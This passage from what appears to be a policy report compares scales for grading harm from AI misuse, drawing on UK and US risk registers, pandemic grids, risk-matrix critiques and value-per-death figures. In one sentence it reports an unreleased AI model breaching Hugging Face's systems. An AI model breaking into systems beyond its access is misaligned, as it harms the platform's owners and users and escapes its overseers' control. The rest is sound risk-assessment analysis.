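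A capability level is a poor guide to how much harm would follow. A novice with a tier 2 model might poison a dozen people or several thousand, depending on the substance and how well the novice could spread it. The levels are also hard to compare across fields. For biological weapons, OpenAI associates the Critical level with an agent that could cause millions of deaths. For cybersecurity, OpenAI refers to a possible "catastrophe" from attacks on military or industrial systems but gives no figure. If one model is Critical for biological weapons and another for cybersecurity, a reader can't tell which could do more damage.

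The levels can also go out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was rewriting its preparedness framework, most of which dates from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its Critical levels. Another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A scale of deaths or costs would need less revision as models improve, because a thousand deaths are equally bad whatever models can do.

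### Scales with more than one grade

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto and colleagues propose the scale most like a government's. It has six harm severity levels, with limits for deaths, damage in dollars and lost jobs. There are also descriptions of geopolitical, economic, environmental and social harm. For economic damage, they run as follows:

| Level | Economic damage |
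|---|---|
| 1 | Temporary disruption of an industry |
| 2 | A major product recall and a crisis at a major company |
| 3 | A significant correction in global markets |
| 4 | A vast reduction in global trade and cooperation |
| 5 | Several sizable countries bankrupt, or the global financial system in collapse |
| 6 | Collapse of the global economy, or AI capturing nearly all economic value |

The scale covers much more severe harm than the UK's, whose top band for cost starts at tens of billions of pounds. Level 6 includes an outcome that emergency planners do not normally consider, in which the economy might keep running but almost all of its value goes to AI.

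The bands also get wider towards the top. Each UK limit for deaths is five times the one before, but Wisakanto and colleagues derived their limits from products of Fibonacci numbers, the sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and so on). Multiplying the first five gives 30. Multiplying that by each of the next three in turn gives 240, 3,120 and 65,520, so the steps grow from eightfold to thirteenfold to twenty-onefold. These figures only illustrate the pattern, because the researchers shifted and rounded the sequence to get practical limits.

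They justify the widening steps by arguing that harm from AI can cascade through society, from a local incident to a threat to civilisation. This is a reasonable argument for a scale with a very high top, but not for this particular sequence of steps. CDC had a firmer basis for its pandemic cut-offs because it took them from past influenza seasons and pandemics, while AI misuse has no comparable record.

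After setting the limits for deaths, Wisakanto and colleagues converted them into equivalent limits for the other kinds of harm. The verbal descriptions leave more room for judgement. For example, an assessor relying on them might give the worldwide IT outage of July 2024 a 1 because it temporarily disrupted many industries, while another might give it a 2 because of the crisis at the company whose faulty update caused it.

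*AI Harmonics* (2025) measures how concentrated AI harm is, without setting any numerical limits. It uses a collection of past AI incidents, each labelled with a category of harm and the groups affected, such as individuals, organisations or society. Assessors rank the groups from least to most severely harmed. For each category, the method then calculates how often each group is harmed and plots a Lorenz curve, a graph economists use to show how unequally income is shared. The area under the curve gives a single figure for how concentrated the harm is.

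Assessors may find it easier to agree on an order than on limits, because they don't have to decide how much worse one harm is than another. But each group has only one severity value. A £50 scam counts the same as one that takes a person's life savings, because both harm an individual. The method also depends on past incidents, so it is more useful for fraud than for a biological attack that has never happened.

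Two other approaches are less like a numerical scale. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have recommended thresholds for "intolerable" AI risks, which developers should not allow, but these don't grade harm below the threshold. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes AI incidents, serious AI incidents and AI disasters. One death is enough for a serious incident. A disaster disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

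Of these proposals, the OECD's borrows most clearly from emergency planning. Its definition of a disaster closely follows the one the United Nations uses for floods and earthquakes. Unusually, the grade depends on who is harmed as well as on the harm. An attack that put 200 people in hospital could be a disaster on a small island but manageable in London.

### Would assessors agree?

Little published evidence shows whether independent assessors would give the same AI scenario the same grade on any of these scales. Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving two teams the same 50 scenarios and counting how often their grades matched.

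The raw percentage would flatter the simpler scales, because assessors sometimes agree by luck. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, compares the agreement observed with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the two teams agree on 80% of the scenarios. If they chose among six levels and used each equally often, they would agree by chance about 17% of the time, and kappa would be 0.76. If they only decided whether each scenario passed a threshold, and each team put half of them above it, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.6. If each team put 90% of the scenarios above the threshold, chance agreement would be 82%, so their actual agreement would be slightly below the level expected by chance.

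The researchers would also need to separate disagreement about the scale's wording from disagreement about how much harm an attack would cause. Some assessors should get a scenario that states the numbers of dead and injured. Any disagreement among them would come from the scale's wording; they might, for example, interpret "serious injury" differently. Others should get only the attacker, the model and the target, and estimate the harm themselves. They would probably disagree much more often, and better wording would do little to reduce that.

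## Can deaths, money and lost services share one score?

Two teams of assessors could agree on how many people an attack would kill, what it would cost and how long the power would be off, and still disagree about how bad it would be overall. To settle that, they need an aggregation rule, which combines scores for different kinds of harm into one overall score. The UK government uses such a rule for its register, but the US Department of Homeland Security decided against having one.

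### Why the UK combines its scores

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 register, says that officials score the seven dimensions and then combine them, but it doesn't explain how. The UK government's 2026 guide adds that impact is "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven. This could mean that officials use only the highest score, or that they use an average weighted towards high scores.

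The government said the water risk rose from 1 to 5 because of larger effects on essential services. If officials took a plain average of the seven scores, raising one of them from 0 to 5 would add only 0.7 to the result. So either the highest score counts for far more than the others, or most of the other scores also rose and the government did not mention it.

A single impact score lets officials put every risk on the same chart, which the Cabinet Office says helps users compare risks and plan for them. Without it, users would have to combine separate scores themselves, and might do so carelessly. For example, a council that can afford either a generator or a flood barrier might have to weigh seven scores for a blackout against seven for a flood.

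### Why the US kept them apart

The US *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* treats the weights as the decision-maker's choice. It calls them "subjective value judgments" that may vary with the decision and the person making it. An agency that runs hospitals could reasonably want different weights from one that insures farms.

The department was also following advice from the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, which had examined its methods at Congress's request. The council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) recommended comparing risks side by side, each in its own units, rather than converting them all to a common measure. It considered a single indicator for both terrorism and natural disasters likely to be "inaccurate or misleading".

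Much of its reasoning was about the quality of the estimates. Analysts can test a flood model against decades of river records, but many kinds of terrorist attack have no precedent, and attackers change their plans when defences change. The social effects of terrorism are also hard to estimate. A combined figure would mix well-supported numbers with guesses, and readers couldn't tell how much was guesswork.

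The reviewers had seen how easily people trust numerical scores. In one briefing, officials gave a high metal fence with barbed wire a protection score of 71 and a six-foot wooden fence a score of 13. The National Research Council reports that nobody from the department could say whether the ratio between the two scores meant anything, yet the officials went on to compare other security measures in the same way.

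Some in the department disagreed. A 2009 working paper from its risk office concluded that terrorism and natural hazards could be compared, but conceded that using the same scale might be a problem. The reviewers replied that the paper relied on an informal poll of analysts who had chosen to take part, and that no general method for such comparisons existed. They also noted that financial firms can express very different risks as the amount of capital needed to survive them, but found no equivalent measure for homeland security.

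This advice is partly compatible with the UK approach. The reviewers objected mainly to putting different hazards on one scale, and they accepted that some analyses would combine several kinds of harm, for example in a weighted sum. In those cases, they wanted the department to report the separate estimates as well. The UK's public register doesn't meet that condition, because it gives the overall score without the seven scores behind it.

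The reviewers were also more optimistic about using a single model to choose between ways to reduce risk. Better disease surveillance, for instance, helps against both a biological attack and an influenza pandemic. An AI company could compare two safeguards that cost the same by estimating how much each would reduce several kinds of misuse, without first deciding which misuse is worst.

### Two attacks that swap places

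The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose that assessors give these scores to a mass poisoning and to a cyberattack on the computers that manage fuel and freight:

| Dimension | Poisoning | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 5 | 2 |
| Behaviour | 3 | 3 |
| Essential services | 1 | 4 |
| Economy | 1 | 4 |
| Environment | 0 | 1 |
| Security | 2 | 3 |
| International | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | **1.7** | **2.7** |
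| **Highest** | **5** | **4** |

The cyberattack ranks as worse if the scores are averaged, but the poisoning does if only the highest score counts. The median, which CDC uses on each axis of its pandemic grid, gives the poisoning a 1 and the cyberattack a 3. CDC can reasonably discount an outlier because its measures on each axis are signs of the same thing, such as how easily a virus spreads. Deaths, money and lost services are separate harms, so discounting an outlier here could mean discounting a thousand deaths.

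Averages also depend on how many dimensions officials divide harm into. If they added an eighth dimension on which the poisoning scored 0, its average would fall to 1.5, though it would kill just as many people. A plain average would have given deaths and casualties 40% of the weight under the five criteria of the 2017 register, but would give them at most 14% under the present seven dimensions.

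Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but ignores how many dimensions the harm affects. A cyberattack that scored 4 for essential services and 0 for everything else would tie with one that scored 4 on all seven dimensions. The rule also tends to make the overall grade too high. Suppose that a risk deserves a 3 on every dimension, and that each score independently has a 10% chance of being one grade too high. There is then about a 52% chance that at least one score is too high, which raises the overall grade to 4. Scores that are too low rarely offset this, because all seven would have to be too low to bring the overall grade down.

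For AI misuse, using the highest score is still better than averaging. An exaggerated grade may lead a company to test a model more than it needed to, but an average could hide the poisoning altogether.

### What the UK bands imply about the value of a death

Taking the highest score makes sense only if a 4 for deaths is about as bad as a 4 for cost. The UK bands therefore imply an exchange rate between lives and money. If "millions of pounds" means £1 million to £10 million, and each later band for cost covers the next power of ten, the upper limits pair up like this:

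| Score | Deaths, upper limit | Cost, upper limit | Implied sum per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | £10 million | £1.25 million |
| 2 | 40 | £100 million | £2.5 million |
| 3 | 200 | £1 billion | £5 million |
| 4 | 1,000 | £10 billion | £10 million |

The implied sum per death doubles at each step because the upper limit for cost grows tenfold while the limit for deaths grows fivefold. The figures stop at £10 million because the top band has no upper limit.

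The register does not state this equivalence, and officials may never have intended it. It is also exact only at the band limits. Within band 4, a cost just over £1 billion scores the same as 1,000 deaths, or about £1 million per death, and a cost just under £10 billion scores the same as 201 deaths, or nearly £50 million per death.

The UK has official values for preventing a death, which it uses to decide whether safety measures are worth their cost. *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), puts a fatal injury at £2,264,000. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself and the rest is for financial costs such as lost output. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives a similar figure of about £2.4 million for a road death (in 2023 prices, despite the title).

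The implied sum per death is about half of HSE's figure at the top of band 1, close to it at the top of band 2, and more than four times as high at the top of band 4. But the bands are so wide that converting a death toll to money at HSE's value never moves the score by more than one grade. The 1,000 deaths at the top of band 4 come to about £2.3 billion, which is also a 4 for cost. The 201 deaths at the bottom of the band come to £455 million, which is a 3.

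The official value is disputed. The London Economic reported on an academic study that called the method behind it invalid and argued for £8.59 million instead of the £1.8 million or so used at the time. The higher figure is closer to what the bands imply for large disasters. One could defend a value per death that rises with the size of the disaster, because 1,000 deaths in one disaster may damage a country more than 1,000 separate accidents, but it is more likely that officials chose convenient limits.

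The UK register's casualty bands imply another exchange rate, of about two casualties to one death. Transport Scotland values a serious road injury at £271,003 and a slight one at £20,892, and by its figures a death is worth about nine serious injuries or 115 slight ones. The UK register also counts illness and mental health effects as casualties, some of them presumably mild, so its bands seem to give injuries a lot of weight.

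Lost services are harder to convert. The government's 2020 examples of level 4 include a power cut affecting a million people for 18 hours and the loss of health care for 20% of the population for a week. The power cut comes to 750,000 person-days, and the loss of health care, in a population of 67 million, comes to about 94 million. If each is as bad as 201 deaths, the bottom of band 4, one death is equivalent to about 3,700 person-days without electricity or 470,000 without health care.

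Electricity should count for more, since everyone uses it daily and most people don't need a doctor in a given week, but it's doubtful that it should count for more than a hundred times as much. The deaths that power cuts cause don't explain the conversion either. On the US assumption of 1.8 deaths per million person-days, 3,700 person-days without electricity would cause less than a hundredth of a death. Nearly all of the score is therefore for the disruption itself, and data on blackouts can't settle how bad that is compared with a death, because that is a moral judgement.

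### Cox's critique of risk matrices

Officials combine scores a second time when they plot each risk's impact against its likelihood on the UK register's chart. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox pointed out that such charts had become popular in fields from counterterrorism to road building, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions. He argued that they can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, and can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes.

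In the UK's 2026 chart, the loss of drinking water is in the same cell as a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill. Another cell contains eight entries, including heatwaves, three kinds of flood, disruption to the gas supply and a nuclear miscalculation between foreign states. Even if the impact scores reflected only deaths, a cell could cover a wide range of expected deaths. A 5% chance of 201 deaths and a 25% chance of 1,000 deaths belong in the same cell, although the expected toll is about 10 for the first and 250 for the second.

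Cox's more serious charge was that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells his example of two fuel leaks that come out in the wrong order under a US military standard. The same thing can happen on the UK's scales if a reader multiplies the two scores, as many organisations do:

| | Chance in five years | Deaths | Scores | Product | Expected deaths |
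|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 24% | 250 | 4 and 4 | 16 | 60 |
| Risk B | 4% | 20,000 | 3 and 5 | 15 | 800 |

Risk A ranks higher although risk B has 13 times the expected toll. Adding the scores would suit the UK's scales better, because each step on either axis is roughly a fivefold change, but the two risks would then tie at 8. The error comes mainly from the open-ended top band, which gives 20,000 deaths the same score as 1,001. Cox warned that matrices do worst when the rarest events are also the most harmful, which is often true of the scenarios that worry AI misuse researchers.

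Colouring the cells in a risk matrix does not solve the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's proof that the colours can agree with the underlying numbers only under certain conditions. For example, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one, because two almost identical risks could fall on either side of that edge.

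Practitioners have defended matrices on practical grounds. Talbot (2018) argues that they keep a workshop on track, help people set priorities consistently and present complicated data in a form that busy managers will look at. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In a separate reply, Talbot agrees with most of the critics' findings but thinks they study the matrix without the information people put into it. He compares this to testing a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, where you can't learn much about how patients use the drug.

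This defence is fair for the UK register, where experts debate the evidence before placing a risk on the matrix, and planners work from the separate consequences of each scenario. It is weaker when a matrix score triggers a decision automatically. A company that withheld any model whose misuse scenario scored 16 or more would withhold a model that posed risk A and release one that posed risk B, however good the discussion had been.

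### How "moderate" became 200 deaths

A merged score is also easy to misread. In July 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the new register rated a cyberattack on data centres as "moderate". It explained the rating using the band 3 limits for deaths, casualties and cost, including "up to 200" deaths. The magazine reported the same rating for attacks on a water company and on police systems.

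Three such different attacks are unlikely to have the same estimated deaths, casualties and cost, so the magazine probably took the overall score of 3 and read across that row of the government's table. But an attack on data centres could get a 3 for disrupting essential services, even if it killed no one.

If officials take the highest score, "up to 200" is a correct upper limit on deaths, since more deaths would have raised the grade, but readers still get the impression that the government expects many deaths. If officials use a weighted average, "up to 200" isn't a limit, because low scores elsewhere could offset a high score for deaths.

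The same mistake would be worse for a score of 5. A reader who looked up the loss of drinking water in the table would expect it to kill more than 1,000 people and cost tens of billions of pounds, although the government raised the score because of essential services. Naming the dimension behind a grade, as in "5, essential services", would prevent most of these errors. An AI developer that publishes a single grade for a misuse scenario could do the same without revealing how the attack would work.

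### Thresholds joined by "or"

An AI threat model often has to support a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release. Assessors can make this decision without an overall score by setting a separate threshold for each kind of harm and acting if a scenario passes any of them. The state laws on catastrophic risk do this, with one threshold for deaths or serious injuries and another for property damage.

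This gives the same result as taking the highest score and acting above a certain grade, but it's easier to apply and harder to misread. Each threshold keeps its own unit, so a developer can report that a scenario passed the threshold for deaths and nobody will mistake that for a claim about cost. Assessors can also stop early. If they are confident that an attack would kill 300 people and the threshold is 50, they don't have to estimate the economic damage.

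Thresholds joined in this way still imply an exchange rate, which can be found by dividing the money by the number of people:

| Threshold | People | Money | Implied sum per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| US assessment of 2011, cyberattack on infrastructure | 1 | $100 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI, preparedness framework | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |

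(OpenAI's figures use the lowest values that "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" could mean.) All of these are far above HSE's value, about $2.9 million at $1.30 to the pound. The states' figure applies to a serious injury as well as a death, and it is more than 50 times the official UK value for a serious road injury.

According to *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011*, the department never treated its thresholds for money and casualties as equivalent. That is reasonable, because a threshold shows only that a harm is large enough to count, and two harms that meet their thresholds may not be equally bad. But the thresholds still decide which scenarios get attention. Under the state laws, an attack that kills 51 people qualifies and one that destroys $900 million of property does not, even though the property loss equals about 300 deaths at HSE's value.

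Separate thresholds also miss harms that fall just short on several counts. An attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both of the states' thresholds if it seriously injured nobody else. A developer could catch such cases by expressing each harm as a fraction of its threshold and adding the fractions. This attack would score 0.9 for deaths and 0.9 for property, for a total of 1.8, which is above the 1 needed to trigger action. This method treats $20 million of damage as equal to one death, and the developer would have to be willing to defend that figure.

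## What happens when harm passes the top band or crosses borders?

A UK grade stops at 5, while a sum of fractions of a threshold keeps rising as an attack gets worse. The top band covers all death tolls above 1,000 and all economic losses from tens of billions of pounds upwards. The scale also mainly counts harm inside the UK, but someone in one country can use an AI model to attack people in fifty others.

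### One grade for very different disasters

In the pandemic scenario of the UK government's 2025 register, half the population falls ill. Of those, 4% need hospital care (about 1.34 million people) and 2.5% die (up to 840,000, or one in 80 of the whole population). The scenario assumes that neither the government nor the public manages to slow the disease. The 2026 guide still assumes that up to half the population falls ill, but warns that the real share could be higher or lower.

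A civil nuclear accident also scored 5 in 2025. In the scenario, radioactive material escapes from a UK site and some people there need treatment. The government expects no immediate deaths beyond the site, although more people might develop cancer later. An accident at a foreign plant near the UK scored 5 too, though it would probably cause no immediate radiation sickness in the UK. These grades presumably reflect contaminated land, lost food production and cost.

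The internal assessment behind the 2023 register, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, separates the risks a little better because it gives each one a points total as well as a grade. The pandemic got 103 points out of 145. An outbreak of a new disease that infected 2,000 people and killed a quarter of them got 48 points and a grade of 4.

The pandemic would kill 1,680 times as many people as the outbreak, but deaths can account for hardly any of the 55-point gap between their scores. If deaths are a single indicator worth up to 5 points, the outbreak's 500 deaths earned 4 points and the pandemic's 840,000 earned 5. Most of the gap came from other harms, such as lost services. The pandemic scored 35 out of 45 points for lost services, and the outbreak scored 17.

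On the same pages, the outbreak scored 5 for both the economy and essential services but 4 overall, so officials did not combine the seven dimensions by simply taking the highest score. They did not take a plain average either, which would have been about 3.

The top band for cost is just as broad. At HSE's value for preventing a death, the pandemic's 840,000 deaths alone would come to £1.9 trillion, 190 times the £10 billion at which the band presumably starts.

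### Extending the scale

The simplest repair is to carry on with the same fivefold steps. Ten bands above 1,000 deaths are enough to include everyone alive:

| Band | Deaths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,001–5,000 | Attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 6 | 5,001–25,000 | – |
| 7 | 25,001–125,000 | – |
| 8 | 125,001–625,000 | Haiti earthquake of 2010 |
| 9 | 625,001–3.1 million | UK pandemic scenario |
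| 10 | 3.1–15.6 million | Covid-19 worldwide, official count |
| 11 | 15.6–78 million | 1918 influenza worldwide, by common estimates |
| 12 | 78–391 million | UK pandemic scenario, if it killed the same share of people everywhere |
| 13 | 391 million–2 billion | – |
| 14 | 2–9.8 billion | Everyone alive |

The UK pandemic scenario falls in band 9, the fifth of the ten.

Longer scales also show more clearly how wrong a forecast was. In the 2017 register, officials expected a new infectious disease, such as a novel coronavirus, to kill up to 100 people. Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired a committee on risk planning, told the House of Lords in January 2023 that some 211,000 people had since died. The forecast is a 3 on the current scale and the outcome a 5, an error of two grades. The extended scale raises the outcome to an 8 and the error to five grades. But in the same register, officials expected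 pandemic influenza to kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, so they had considered a toll this large from a different virus.

Cost needs different treatment because the existing cost bands grow tenfold at each step. If that continued, band 9 would start at £100 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. An attack that destroyed a year of global output would then score 8 for cost, one grade below a pandemic that killed 840,000 people in the UK. If the cost bands instead grew fivefold at each step from £10 billion, the attack would score 10.

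### Could assessors tell the bands apart?

Assessors probably couldn't use all ten bands reliably. In 2011, the US Department of Homeland Security accepted a tenfold margin of error. With that margin, the true toll behind an estimate of 840,000 deaths could be anywhere from 84,000 to 8.4 million, which covers bands 7 to 10. The 2017 range for pandemic influenza covers bands 6 to 9.

The worst plausible case is also hard to estimate. An older planning document, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), puts the reasonable worst case for influenza at up to 750,000 deaths, but warns that much worse pandemics are possible. According to the document, there was no known evidence that a virus that spreads easily tends to be milder, so a new one could be both highly infectious and very dangerous.

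Better science may not help much at the top of the scale. Asteroid collisions are arguably the best understood global catastrophe. Yet according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Risk & Decision Analysis* page, a 2018 paper by Seth Baum found that researchers still had a poor understanding of how a collision would affect people, especially if it was very large, because so much depends on the aftermath. Estimates for a large AI-assisted attack would also depend on the aftermath, and on what the attacker chose to do.

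Wider bands would suit these estimates better. Merging the ten bands in pairs leaves five, with upper limits of 25,000, 625,000, 15.6 million, 391 million and 9.8 billion deaths, each 25 times the last. If an estimate of 840,000 deaths was wrong by a factor of ten, the true figure could then fall in only two bands.

### What a higher grade could change

UK planners lose little when a grade stops at 5, because they prepare from the scenario's own figures. A hospital manager can plan for 1.34 million people needing treatment whether the scenario is graded 5 or 9.

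Whether AI companies need finer grades within the top band depends on the decision. Some company thresholds start at thousands of deaths, which is already inside the UK's top band. A company that withholds any model above such a threshold would do so for 5,000 deaths or five million, so finer grades would not affect that choice. They matter when the company decides how much to spend on prevention.

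Two attacks can both score 5 even when the same safeguard is much easier to justify against one than the other. Suppose that each attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a year. One would kill 2,000 people and the other 840,000, and a safeguard costing £5 million a year would halve the chance of either. It would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths a year from the smaller attack and 42 from the larger. At HSE's value for preventing a death, those benefits are worth about £226,000 and £95 million a year, so the safeguard is well worth its cost against the larger attack and hard to justify against the smaller one.

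### Risks that registers leave out

Extending the impact scale does not help with risks that are left off the register. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the report of Arbuthnot's House of Lords committee, found that the UK's assessment had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks". It added that scoring likelihood and impact could mislead people about priorities and give them false confidence. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Sam Hilton told the committee that the UK was probably poorly prepared for extreme risks, which the evidence defined as those that could kill thousands of people, harm tens of thousands or do significant lasting damage.

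The committee also criticised the assessment for looking only two years ahead. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told members that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". Another witness, Piers Millett, said senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea that a disease could still infect tens of millions of people and kill millions.

The 2019 cut-off for accidents and natural hazards, a 1 in 100,000 chance a year, could create this bias even if officials estimated everything correctly. Suppose a hazard had a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth. Officials would leave it out, although its expected toll in the UK alone would be about 340 deaths a year. They would include an accident with a one in ten chance each year of killing 1,000 people, which has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year.

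In a 2023 paper on national risk assessments, Boyd and Wilson found the same gap in other countries. They looked at five assessments, and Kevin Kohler looked at nine in a separate report. None seemed to include many, if any, of the risks that could cause a global catastrophe. According to Kohler, only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top bands that roughly matched the impact of Covid-19, and even those could not distinguish it from a worse pandemic. When Boyd and Wilson used the Swiss method in a workshop on nuclear war, they found its top bands "seriously inadequate".

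Boyd and Wilson would drop the matrix and rank risks by expected harm, using an agreed type of scenario and time period. This would remove the problem of the top band, since expected deaths have no upper limit. But the ranking would depend heavily on poorly known probabilities. In the Swiss assessment, the chance of a severe solar storm fell from 1 in 80 a year in 2015 to 1 in 1,700 in 2020, which would cut its expected harm to about a twentieth. Boyd and Wilson reply that governments already assess risks this uncertain, so uncertainty is a poor reason for leaving out only the largest ones. That seems right, though a ranking would need to show how far each risk could move.

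The UK government replied that it agreed with "the spirit" of the Lords report. It accepted many of the recommendations, promised to consider others, and said its own reviews had already identified many of the improvements. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a briefing from CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, credits the government with an earlier commitment to build resilience against "low probability, catastrophic-impact events".

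The UK government described the review behind its 2023 register as the most substantial since the assessment began, and said the Lords inquiry had informed it. Officials now assess accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two, but the top impact band is still open-ended. The longer period makes little difference to the likelihood ratings of the rarest events. Boyd and Wilson put the chance of an eruption like Tambora's in 1815, which could devastate harvests worldwide, at 1 in 625 a year. That is about 0.3% over two years and 0.8% over five, and both figures fall in the same likelihood band on today's scale.

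### Congress's list of catastrophes

The United States has tried assessing the largest risks separately. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate a study of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND (2024) carried out the study, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. An eruption like Tambora's has nearly a 5% chance of occurring over 30 years.

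The Act separates two levels of severity. A global catastrophic risk could seriously harm or set back civilisation across the world, and an existential risk could end in human extinction. An event that killed half of humanity would be in the lower level. The Act sets no numerical threshold for either level. Assessors would easily agree on whether an outcome was extinction, but they could disagree about whether a pandemic that killed 100 million people had set civilisation back or only caused terrible suffering.

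Unlike the UK register, RAND's list includes AI as a separate hazard, alongside nuclear war and pandemics. Assessors can therefore classify disasters that start with an AI system and fit no older category. But assessors using such a list need a rule for classifying an AI-assisted pandemic, or they could count the same deaths under both AI and pandemics.

### Harm in other countries

The UK register's scores focus "primarily on domestic impacts", even when the event happens abroad. In 2025 the register gave a nuclear miscalculation between foreign states a 4, one grade below an accident at a British nuclear site, although nuclear weapons could kill far more people. It gave a humanitarian crisis overseas a 3. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed about 200,000 people, a death toll that would score 5 if it had happened in the UK. Foreign deaths can still affect a UK score indirectly, for example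 if survivors flee to other countries or the government sends aid.

This is sensible for a government deciding how many hospital beds its country needs, but much less so for a company that releases a model worldwide. Suppose a criminal uses the model to sabotage software that hospitals in 50 countries rely on, and 40 patients die in each country. Every country that used the UK scale would record a 2 for deaths, even though the attack killed 2,000 people in total, which is a 5 on the same scale.

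The UK pandemic scenario has the same problem on a larger scale. If the disease killed one person in 80 everywhere, about 100 million people would die, and fewer than one in a hundred of them would be in the UK. An AI developer should therefore grade the worldwide toll. It could also estimate the deaths in each country, since each government would need that figure for its own plans.

### Deaths per head

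A worldwide count treats every death equally, but 500 deaths would strain a small country much more than a large one. The table compares that toll in three countries. The last two columns give the number of deaths that would kill the same share of the UK population, and its band on the extended scale:

| Country | Population | Deaths per million | Equivalent UK toll | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
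| Iceland | 390,000 | 1,280 | 86,000 | 7 |
| UK | 67 million | 7.5 | 500 | 4 |
| India | 1.45 billion | 0.3 | 23 | 2 |

Per-head figures are a better guide to whether a country could cope. Iceland would almost certainly need foreign doctors after an attack that injured people on this scale, while India could move its own doctors between states. But per-head figures are an absurd measure of how bad the deaths are, because one death in Iceland would count as much as about 3,700 in India. An AI company that relied on these grades would have much less reason to prevent an attack in Delhi than the same attack in Reykjavik.

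Scaling the UK's bands to other countries' populations also gives strange results. Iceland's top band would start at six deaths, so a minibus crash could count as catastrophic. India's would start at about 22,000.

The case for a relative scale is stronger for money, because a country's income largely determines how well it can absorb a loss. Boyd and Wilson cite a European Commission recommendation that national assessments include any risk, however rare, that could cost more than 0.6% of national income. For the UK, that threshold is roughly £18 billion, which is in the top band for cost. For a country with an income of £20 billion, it is £120 million, which the UK scale would grade as a 3. A developer could use the same percentage to flag attacks that a particular country might struggle to pay for, while still grading the total cost in pounds or dollars.

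## Do the scales capture harm that kills few people or builds up slowly?

A threshold based on national income can flag an attack that kills nobody, but only if someone can estimate what the attack would cost. The US Department of Homeland Security tried to estimate this for cyberattacks in 2011 and could not. The UK government does grade cyberattacks, mostly as "moderate". Fraud and the production of abusive images are harder to grade, because a single crime is far too small to count as a national emergency, but a year of such crimes can do as much damage as a national emergency.

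### Cyberattacks in the US assessment

The 2011 assessment had one entry for attacks on data and another for attacks with physical effects, such as damage to a dam or the power grid. *Cyber Event affecting Data* (2015), from the project's files, lists deaths, injuries and direct economic loss as "not determined" for both entries because the analysts could not obtain defensible estimates. They also had no figure for psychological distress, which they calculated from the numbers of people killed, injured and displaced.

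That left two of the six measures, displacement and environmental harm. For attacks on data, the analysts estimated that no one would be displaced and that there would be no environmental harm. These were the department's only results for such attacks, and they suggested no harm at all, even though an attack had to cost at least $1 billion to be included. For attacks with physical effects, the best estimate was 400 people displaced, with no upper limit.

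The damage was hard to estimate because it depends on which system the attackers reach, how resilient it is and whether its owner has backups. Past cases were a poor guide. In 141 data breaches from 2009, the average number of stolen records was about 1.4 million and the median was 1,082. An assessor who used the average would describe a breach nearly 1,300 times as large as the typical one, but using the median would ignore the few breaches that accounted for most of the losses.

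The analysts also gave experts the example of the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading wiped about $1 trillion off US share prices within minutes. The crash was an accident, but they thought an attack on trading systems might do something similar. Prices soon recovered, so one assessor could record a loss of $1 trillion, which is a 5 on the UK scale for cost, while another could record almost nothing, which might be a 0.

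Four years later, another part of the department, the Office of Cyber and Infrastructure Analysis, tried again. Its *Cyber-Risk Scoping Study for the Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015) rated the risk from different kinds of attack and how it would change by 2020. It rated attacks that only block access to a website "low, increasing slightly" and theft of intellectual property from innovative companies "high, increasing significantly". It rated the risk from attacks on the control systems of gas pipelines, waterworks and the power grid, which could do the most physical harm, as "unclear".

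These ratings combine how often attacks happen, how powerful they are and how much harm they do, so a "high" could mean frequent thefts or one ruinous attack. The office acknowledged that its study did not give comparable estimates of loss. It also warned that the evidence depended on which victims were willing to come forward, so a field might have many reports only because its victims were more open about attacks.

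The study did suggest what kind of harm to expect, quoting the US intelligence agencies' view that a "Cyber-Armageddon" was unlikely and that a long series of low-to-moderate attacks would instead do cumulative harm to the economy and national security. If that view was right, an assessment designed to measure single catastrophes measured the wrong kind of harm.

### How the UK grade rose

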